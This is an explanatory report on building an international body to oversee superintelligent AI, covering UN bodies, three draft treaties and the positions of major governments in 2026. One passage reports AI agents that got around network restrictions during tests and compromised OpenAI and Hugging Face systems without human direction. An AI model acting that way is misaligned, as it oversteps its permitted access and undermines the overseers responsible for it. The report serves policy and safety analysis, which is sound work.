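# Building an international body to regulate superintelligent AI when governments disagree about oversight

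## What an international body for superintelligence would do

An international body for superintelligence would be an organisation that governments create by treaty and give some power over the most advanced AI. No such body exists, but researchers have published several designs since 2025. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments disagree about what such a body should oversee and how strictly.

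Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Governments have not agreed on a legal definition. Frontier AI is a simpler idea and means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. A rule for frontier AI therefore covers different systems every few months, whereas superintelligence is a fixed level of ability.

Neither term describes something an inspector can count, so several drafts instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip rated at about 990 trillion operations a second, would need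 about 128 years to do that much arithmetic. Developers instead run thousands of expensive, specialised chips at once, which outsiders have some hope of finding. Compute is an imperfect measure because algorithms improve, so the same amount yields a more capable model each year.

### Why national rules might not be enough

The argument that matters most for superintelligence is that a country that stops racing alone hands the lead to whoever is next. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China made a pact with no enforcement elsewhere, a third country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures are rough, and it is hard to say how much six months would matter because nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence.

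Another argument for an international body is that AI crosses borders easily. A model trained in Silicon Valley can be running in Nairobi within seconds, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) puts it, and developers drift toward the most lenient jurisdiction. Failures can spread too. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* and noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

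Many governments also lack the capacity to regulate AI development. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%, according to the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Their governments can regulate how people use AI on their territory but have very little say over how anyone builds it.

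These arguments do not all support the same institution. Unseen incidents and missing expertise are reasons for the modest steps of sharing evidence and agreeing on common tests. Only the racing argument supports limits on development, enforced through inspections. A sceptic could also argue from the compute figures that if two countries hold nine-tenths of the large clusters, parallel national laws would cover most of the problem. The usual reply is that neither government would believe the other was keeping its law unless it could check.

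Some governments want international action. Xinhua reported that, at a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. China has promoted its own organisation, WAICO, since 2025.

### How an international organisation works

An international organisation usually begins as a treaty that sets out its mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. Negotiators agree on the text and governments sign it. Each state then ratifies the treaty, meaning its parliament or another domestic authority approves it, and becomes a party, legally bound by the terms. The treaty normally enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it.

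Many treaty bodies consist of a conference of the parties, an executive council and a secretariat. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has this structure, as does the agency proposed in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, one of the three drafts outlined below. All parties sit in the conference, which meets at least once a year under that draft, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects the council. The executive council is a smaller group of states that makes decisions between conferences. It appoints the director-general and approves challenge inspections, which one party requests at short notice for a site in another. The secretariat is the permanent staff under the director-general. In the proposed agency, it would track AI chips, check what they are computing and review training runs.

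A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and its members cannot vote to bind the others. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, nearly every state in the world, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and acquired them too.

States can consent in advance to rules they have not yet seen. A state that joined the draft superintelligence treaty would agree to let the agency later change technical limits without a new round of ratification. Clauses like this are a large part of what diplomats call the sovereignty cost, the control over its own territory, secrets or laws that a state gives up by joining.

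### Four functions, from the least demanding to the most

"Oversight" can mean several jobs, and they ask very different things of a state.

Of the tasks an international body could take on, assessing the science requires the least from governments. Experts review the evidence and report what they find, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done since 1988. Governments don't have to change their policies, but they do have to tolerate findings they dislike. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence, and says that institutions wither when they lose it.

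Setting standards requires somewhat more of governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes common rules for air travel, and under Article 38 of its founding convention a state that departs from one must notify the organisation. Völkerrechtsblog credits this modest duty with the near-universal adoption of the rules, since every state can see who deviates. The AI equivalent might be a shared way of testing frontier models, or a common form for reporting incidents. Such a duty would not stop a government that is willing to deviate openly.

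Inspection requires a state to admit foreign inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses on-site inspections, checks of facility designs and environmental sampling to verify that states are keeping their nuclear commitments. States that adopt an Additional Protocol accept closer scrutiny. An AI inspectorate would examine data centres full of commercial and military secrets, so governments would probably resist inspection more than any standard.

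The most demanding function is to prohibit a technology or to put its development under joint control. The OPCW oversees a ban. Its 193 parties have renounced chemical weapons, and its staff monitor the destruction of stockpiles and carry out inspections. The usual example of joint control is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where a council of member states decides the budget and the programme. CERN is a weak precedent because its members remain free to build accelerators at home, whereas a joint superintelligence project would make little sense unless its members gave up building superintelligence separately.

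This ranks what states give up, but they have not always followed that order. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the non-proliferation treaty gave it the task of checking that parties complied. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AI has no comparable agency, so a treaty would have to create one.

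### What the United Nations has built

The UN has a body to assess the science of AI and a forum to discuss the results. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both on 26 August 2025, and the Assembly's records show that it passed without a vote.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The Panel must give the General Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may also issue briefs on particular subjects. Its remit excludes military AI, a serious gap for anyone worried about a secret state programme.

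The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but may get it too late to act on it. It also found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

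The report made no policy recommendations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs chose not to make any, arguing that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. The resolution had given them little scope to make recommendations anyway.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not need UN approval for its findings, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). By contrast, governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. But the resolution asks the AI Panel only to synthesise existing research and gives it no right to demand anything from a company. Its September 2026 brief on the OpenAI incident drew on what the two companies had disclosed, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and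 published research.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the Panel's brief had treated the breach mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the system's goals were not the ones its makers intended. They saw a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law already exists, and they criticised the Panel as opaque. In its press release, the Panel had called neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but it considered the possibility that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own to be graver. Which side is right bears on whether a treaty is needed, because a national court can deal with a careless company but is much less able to deal with a flaw in methods that developers in several countries use.

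The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly forum, lasting up to two days, where governments meet with companies, academics and civil society. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together with those other groups. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The formal product of each session is a summary by its two co-chairs. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The Dialogue will need the General Assembly to renew its mandate to meet after that.

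The resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue is not a treaty, and it gives them no power to bind anyone, set rules or inspect sites. Guterres is now asking for more than they were designed to deliver. He told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that states must use them to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That would be standard-setting and perhaps the start of inspection, and governments would have to negotiate it themselves.

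### Three draft treaties

Three published drafts go all the way to the most demanding function. None of them came from a government.

The ISIA draft accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Under the draft, parties would ban superintelligence development and large training runs, and gather their AI chips into declared sites. A new International Superintelligence Agency, open to all parties, would monitor the sites.

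Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the US–China council draft in November 2025. It would impose a similar halt, with limits on training and on some research, but would put the United States and China in charge at first and bring in other countries over time. The researchers concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental consortium that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The United States and a group of allies would fund a joint project that would hire one or more AI companies and eventually build superintelligence. They would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive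 a share of the equity and access to the project's AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Scher and colleagues, belong to MIRI, so their two drafts should not be counted as independent support for a halt. All three drafts would end unsupervised frontier training, but they differ on whether anyone should continue under supervision. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align a superintelligence, so the only acceptable course is to wait. Forethought hopes that a project without close rivals could slow down at the dangerous moments, and that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable.

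The two proposals also use different thresholds. The ISIA draft defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is intended to produce superintelligence. Forethought's text uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its threshold, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met that definition.

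## What governments want from oversight and what they refuse

No government wrote any of these drafts, so turning one into a treaty starts with finding out what governments would accept. Speeches are the weakest evidence, because leaders say different things to different audiences. Votes are better, and laws are the best of the three, because a government that refuses to license its own AI developers is very unlikely to let a foreign agency do it.

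### The United States

The United States objects mostly to who would do the overseeing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would accept no centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. A month later, American diplomats told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was counterproductive to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). That wording would also cover a new agency outside the UN.

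The statement leaves two openings. In it, the administration offers to engage with individual countries on AI. The administration also calls compliance with arms control agreements essential and asks all states to hold violators accountable. The second passage is about existing weapons treaties, but it shows that the administration does not object in principle to checking whether states comply with their agreements.

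The General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI without a vote, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Panel can only summarise research, so the United States was opposing even a very light form of oversight. The delegate also said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

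A government's vote for a panel of 40 scientists is very weak evidence that it would admit inspectors. The vote also doesn't show where every government stood on the Panel. Seventy-two of the 193 members did not vote, and Ukraine abstained even though it supported the Panel, because it suspected the expert Russia had nominated of a conflict of interest.

American law is consistent with the speeches. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, Tanner and colleagues report. In September a group of technology executives agreed with President Donald Trump to follow a voluntary code of conduct on safety, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). An international licensing scheme would therefore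 have no American licensing scheme to build on.

Trump restated the position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". In the Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strict domestic rules too, while opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out only rules from abroad. "Globalist" fits better with what Kratsios had said, but a negotiator should listen to the recording.

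Some members of Congress want nearly the opposite. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. These proposals are weak evidence of what Congress would pass, but they show that some members openly support the goal of the ISIA draft and that the administration's position could change before a treaty ends.

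### China

China wants governments to settle the rules together, as formal equals, with the UN at the centre and help for poorer countries as a main purpose. At the Security Council in February 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked states to uphold sovereign equality, respect each other's chosen path of development and stay out of each other's internal affairs (Global Issues, *Amid 'clear' threat of nuclear war*, 2025). Wang was not speaking about AI, but Chinese officials have applied much the same ideas to it. After the vote on the UN Panel, China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue".

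President Xi Jinping has asked for shared rules and technical standards, and China has founded WAICO to promote them. At APEC he also told leaders to keep trade and technology development open, according to the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026). In Chinese diplomacy, calling for openness is partly a way to object to American limits on chip sales.

Xi's statements about control are the most relevant to a superintelligence treaty. In Washington in September 2026 he said both countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but it could mean that an officer must approve each missile launch, or that nobody may train a model that its developers could not shut down. Only the second meaning is close to what the ISIA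 draft would require.

At an earlier round of U.S.-China AI talks, under the Biden administration, American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected strongly to export controls on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The foreign ministry's department for North America led China's side instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. Beijing apparently saw the talks as part of managing relations with Washington.

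Non-interference is also hard to reconcile with admitting foreign inspectors to data centres, and Xi does not offer to admit any in these speeches. But China has compromised on the principle before. In 1997 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for challenge inspections. Supporting UN governance of AI has required little of China so far, because none of the bodies the UN has created for AI can carry out inspections.

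### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States rejects global bodies but has been making small agreements with China. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each meeting produced some result on AI.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September, they named it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and added a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Trump nevertheless said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

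By November Trump had shifted slightly. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, on the same day as his speech against regulation, he told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The speech and the interview are consistent if Trump accepts rules that he and Xi settle between themselves but rejects rules imposed by anyone else. That position would match the American statement of October 2025, though this interpretation may read too much into an offhand answer.

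Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led on the subject for the American side, has been more specific. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go considerably further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it rests on an American official's account of the conversation. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi asked for coordination against AI security risks and Trump asked for cooperation, but no particular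 safety mechanism is described, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The word "superintelligence" can mislead anyone drafting a treaty, because it has two meanings. The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred label, which in that usage covers all AI, including today's public chatbots. The draft treaties reserve the term for AI far more capable than that. The two governments could therefore easily agree to a clause promising to "manage the risks of superintelligence" without committing to anything about the systems that worry the drafters.

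The incident channel also lacks detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it. Two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By comparison, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in 1987, they welcomed an agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. The AI channel will deserve more weight once it has an office, a duty officer and a list of reportable events.

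Each government still treats the other as a rival. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon, but Fudan University (2026), in a comment on the May summit, called the long-term prospects promising. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

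### Europe and the Paris Call

The European Union is the strongest large supporter of binding rules, and its AI Act already places legal duties on developers. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months, which suggests there are limits to how strict it will be when competitors have no such law. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, its representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU would probably resist a treaty that stopped it from keeping stricter rules at home.

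Britain, which is no longer bound by EU law, made a more practical request after the Panel vote. It asked the experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Such a request is easy to make, and any future inspectorate would face the same one.

In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Negotiators can still use the Call to see that a group of governments and leading developers will endorse testing and incident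 reports when doing so requires little of them. Bessent wants to discuss the same two items with China.

Many governments evidently want both UN oversight and American chips, and will avoid choosing between them for as long as they can, so they do not divide neatly into a camp for rules and a camp for growth. In June 2026 the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. So did Costa Rica, which had steered the resolution creating the UN Panel through the General Assembly, and El Salvador, which was about to co-chair the UN's Global Dialogue.

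### Russia and India

Russia voted for the UN Panel, as did China and America's European allies, according to Newsday. It also nominated one of the panel's experts. Russia has little of the world's AI computing power, so its leverage comes mainly from its Security Council veto.

The best recent guide to what Moscow would refuse is the joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, although it concerns other matters. In it, they call state consent and the immunity of officials "of paramount importance" and warn the International Criminal Court and "similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, concludes that the three leaders agree on little except that nobody should hold them to account. Putin said the text would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi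 and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The passage on courts concerns prosecutions and should not be read too broadly. Still, all three governments hold vetoes in the Security Council and would probably fight a clause that let a court or a majority vote rule against them without their consent.

India's position is harder to determine. France invited it as a partner country to the June 2026 G7 summit, where AI was on the agenda. In November 2025, India's IT ministry recommended relying on existing law for now rather than writing a separate AI statute. India's nuclear history may be a better guide to its position. It has long objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets some states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. It might object on the same grounds to the US–China council draft, which would put two countries in charge at first. This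 is an inference from nuclear policy, and a negotiator would need to check it with New Delhi before relying on it.

### Governments without frontier developers

Most governments have no company near the frontier and very few of the chips, and they ask first for capacity. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Because governments are the voters in a conference of the parties, the views of researchers and campaigners alone are a poor guide to what those voters care about.

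The ranking doesn't show that these governments think AI is safe. A ministry with no engineers who can test a frontier model may well see building capacity as the way to make AI safer. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries at the UN) and China, asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping the rules. So this bloc is more willing than the United States to accept international governance, provided it has a say in it.

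Both demands came up at the Bridgetown summit. Mia Mottley, who reported the call for human control of frontier models, also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua reported that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity.

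At this summit, António Guterres asked for a framework within a year. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, but did not ask for a halt. His term ends with the year, so the deadline will fall under his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen in late November. AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. As of late 2026, that is a fair description of the prospects for strict regulation, but it may prove too bleak for testing and incident reports, which the two countries have at least begun to discuss.

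### Four kinds of disagreement

These positions differ for four separate reasons. Governments disagree about how large the risk is, what values the rules should serve, who would gain from restraint, and whether rivals would keep their word. A crude piece of accounting shows how the reasons fit together. A government has reason to join a treaty when

*r* × *L* > *g* + *q* × *c* + *v*

Here *r* is how much the treaty would lower the probability of a catastrophe, and *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be. On the other side, *g* is what the government gives up by holding back, *q* is the chance that a rival cheats without being caught, *c* is the damage if that happens, and *v* is how much the government loses by living under rules it dislikes. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but each disagreement concerns a different part of the sum, so a remedy for one may not resolve another.

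**Estimates of the risk differ widely.** Trump calls AI "almost completely good", while a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. Evidence might narrow this gap if it comes from a source the doubter trusts, but concessions on tariffs will not. Since the United States opposed the UN Panel, results from American laboratories or from the testing exchange with China would probably persuade Washington more than the Panel's reports would.

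Governments could begin before they all agree, as they did with ozone. In March 1985 they signed a framework convention that contained no limits on chemicals. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later, and the Montreal Protocol set limits in 1987. But AI may advance too fast to allow two years between the warning and the limits.

**Governments disagree about what values the rules should serve.** The American representative in Geneva spoke of "liberty-preserving" uses, Chinese officials speak of non-interference, and many European governments have signed a Council of Europe convention that ties AI to human rights and democracy. Drafters can avoid much of this disagreement by keeping the mandate narrow. States with opposite ideas about free speech all gave up chemical weapons, and a treaty that only halts superintelligence can likewise leave censorship and surveillance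 to national law. The disagreement would be harder to avoid in a joint project such as Forethought's, because its members would have to decide whose values the finished system should follow.

Negotiators have room to bargain over who gains from restraint. A freeze would deny the United States the chance to extend its lead and leave China in second place, so both can feel they are losing. A country with no frontier developer would lose little, and an offer of chips or revenue could turn that loss into a gain. Such a country might sign even if it thought the risk slight. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain by recognising a right to peaceful nuclear technology for states that gave up the bomb. Forethought's offer of equity and access follows the same logic, and the regional pools proposed at Bridgetown would be a cheaper version. The pools would give inspectors more sites to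 watch, so it would make sense to attach them to declared data centres.

Relief from chip controls is the obvious thing to offer China, but this bargain cannot achieve much on its own because Washington restricts chips largely out of distrust of what China would do with them.

**Whether rivals can be trusted.** Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing American developers' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Warmer relations between the leaders would not resolve such a charge, and chip restrictions tightened despite the friendly summits of 2026. Only verification lowers *q*, because it makes a party likely to catch cheating in time to respond. Governments can bargain over how much access inspectors get, but they cannot replace that access with promises of good faith.

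Governments do not always give their real reason for refusing oversight. The American delegate who objected to the Panel cited sovereignty and then economic competition, which call for different responses. A treaty can address concerns about sovereignty with narrow powers and a right to withdraw, but those terms would not win over a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its competitors. Negotiators can test a stated reason by asking what would change the government's answer. If it still refuses after an offer of reliable inspections, distrust was probably not its main objection.

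### Positions in December 2026

The openings in the last column are inferences from each government's record. No government has offered them.

| Government or group | What it wants overseen, and by whom | What it refuses | Strength of the evidence | Possible opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Serious incidents and military use, through direct deals with China; model testing at home, voluntary for companies | Control by the UN or any other global body; mandatory licensing | Strong: a UN vote, an executive order, repeated speeches. "Minimum guardrails" has no definition | A US–China agreement with its own checks, which others could join later |
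| China | Shared rules and standards, set by states as equals through the UN; human control of AI; capacity-building | Interference in internal affairs; export controls on chips | Strong on principles, weak on what "human control" requires | Chip access in return for monitoring |
| European Union | AI products and models, under binding law and independent science | Probably any treaty that weakens its own law | Strong: legislation in force, though with delays | Common tests that also satisfy the AI Act |
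| Paris Call signers | Outside testing "where appropriate" and incident alerts | They have accepted no deadlines or common risk limits | Moderate: a voluntary text | A standard form for incident reports |
| Russia | A place in UN bodies | Probably rulings by courts or majorities without its consent | Weak on AI | A seat that recognises its status |
| India | Existing national law for now | Probably a permanent two-tier system | Weak: mostly its nuclear record | An early seat and a timetable for equal treatment |
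| Bridgetown participants and the Group of 77 | Frontier models under human control, with developing countries helping to set the rules | Exclusion from decisions and from computing power | Moderate: joint statements and the UN consultations | Regional computing pools and help with testing |

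## Choosing the forum and the founding members

The United States will discuss AI with China but not under the UN, while China wants the UN at the centre, so there is no obvious forum for negotiating a superintelligence treaty. Governments could hold talks at the UN open to every country, or Washington and Beijing could strike a deal that others join later. Either power could also form its own group. These routes differ in speed, in how much of the world's AI computing power they could bring under a treaty, and in legitimacy, meaning how far other governments accept the body's right to make rules for them.

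The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so a body without the United States could cover at most 25% of that power, even if every other country joined, including China, which has 15%.

| Starting point | Most computing power it could cover | An earlier case | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN negotiation open to all | 100% | Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years of formal talks, then more than 4 until entry into force |
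| US–China agreement that others join | 90% with those two alone | Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 10 months from matching US and Soviet drafts to signature, after years of earlier talks |
| US-led coalition without China | 85% | Intelsat | 2 years from the American satellite law to an interim agreement |
| China-led organisation without the US | 25% | WAICO | Just under a year from proposal to signature |

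### Starting at the United Nations

A UN negotiation has the best claim to legitimacy because every member state can help write the text. But Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, observed in August that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Guterres has since asked for a framework, but it need not be a treaty.

How fast UN talks move depends largely on whether one state can block them. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention, works by consensus. Since 2009 Pakistan has used that rule to stop the conference from negotiating a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs.

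Talks that allow voting go much faster. In 2017 a UN conference wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in under four months and adopted it by 122 votes to 1. But no nuclear-armed state took part, and none has given up a warhead because of it. A superintelligence treaty passed over American and Chinese objections would likewise leave out the two countries that hold about nine-tenths of the computing power.

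Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and his co-author Hall argue for an AI agency linked to the UN. Chesterman had already outlined one, modeled on the IAEA, in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*. The IAEA's history suggests that such an agency could have UN legitimacy without all 193 member governments drafting its statute. After President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, a small group of states led by the United States drafted its statute and then brought in the Soviet Union and a few others. About 80 states approved the text at UN headquarters in 1956. The agency has its own board and budget, and it reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

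A link this loose would probably not satisfy the current American administration, which objects to "other global bodies" as well as to the UN. It would still be easier to defend than a committee of the General Assembly, because the member states that fund the agency would control it directly.

Taiwan complicates any forum close to the UN. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a treaty that tracks chips from the factory needs its cooperation, but it has no UN seat and China would object to treating it as a state. Trade diplomats have worked around this by having Taiwan join the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory and APEC as "Chinese Taipei". The founders of a new AI body could copy either formula if they settled the question of Taiwan's membership before writing the membership clause.

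### The Chinese-led organisation, WAICO

China made the first move on 26 July 2025, when it proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation (CGTN, 2026). Premier Li Qiang presented the idea at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi put it to APEC leaders in South Korea on 1 November, according to TASS's *China proposes establishing global AI cooperation organization*. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join until summer 2026.

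On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Guterres attended, and the next day he told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed a day later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

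*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, cites a Chinese exchange centre's estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. The members' share of computing power is much smaller, because China is the only one of the 37 with companies near the frontier.

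The list includes no G7 or EU members, and neither India nor South Korea. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening ceremony. Magliveras suggests that some governments will never join because they already have their own binding rules, as the EU does, and that WAICO's promoters are arguably not much concerned with Western states. An Asian diplomat quoted by The Next Web said China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "being left behind in the AI race".

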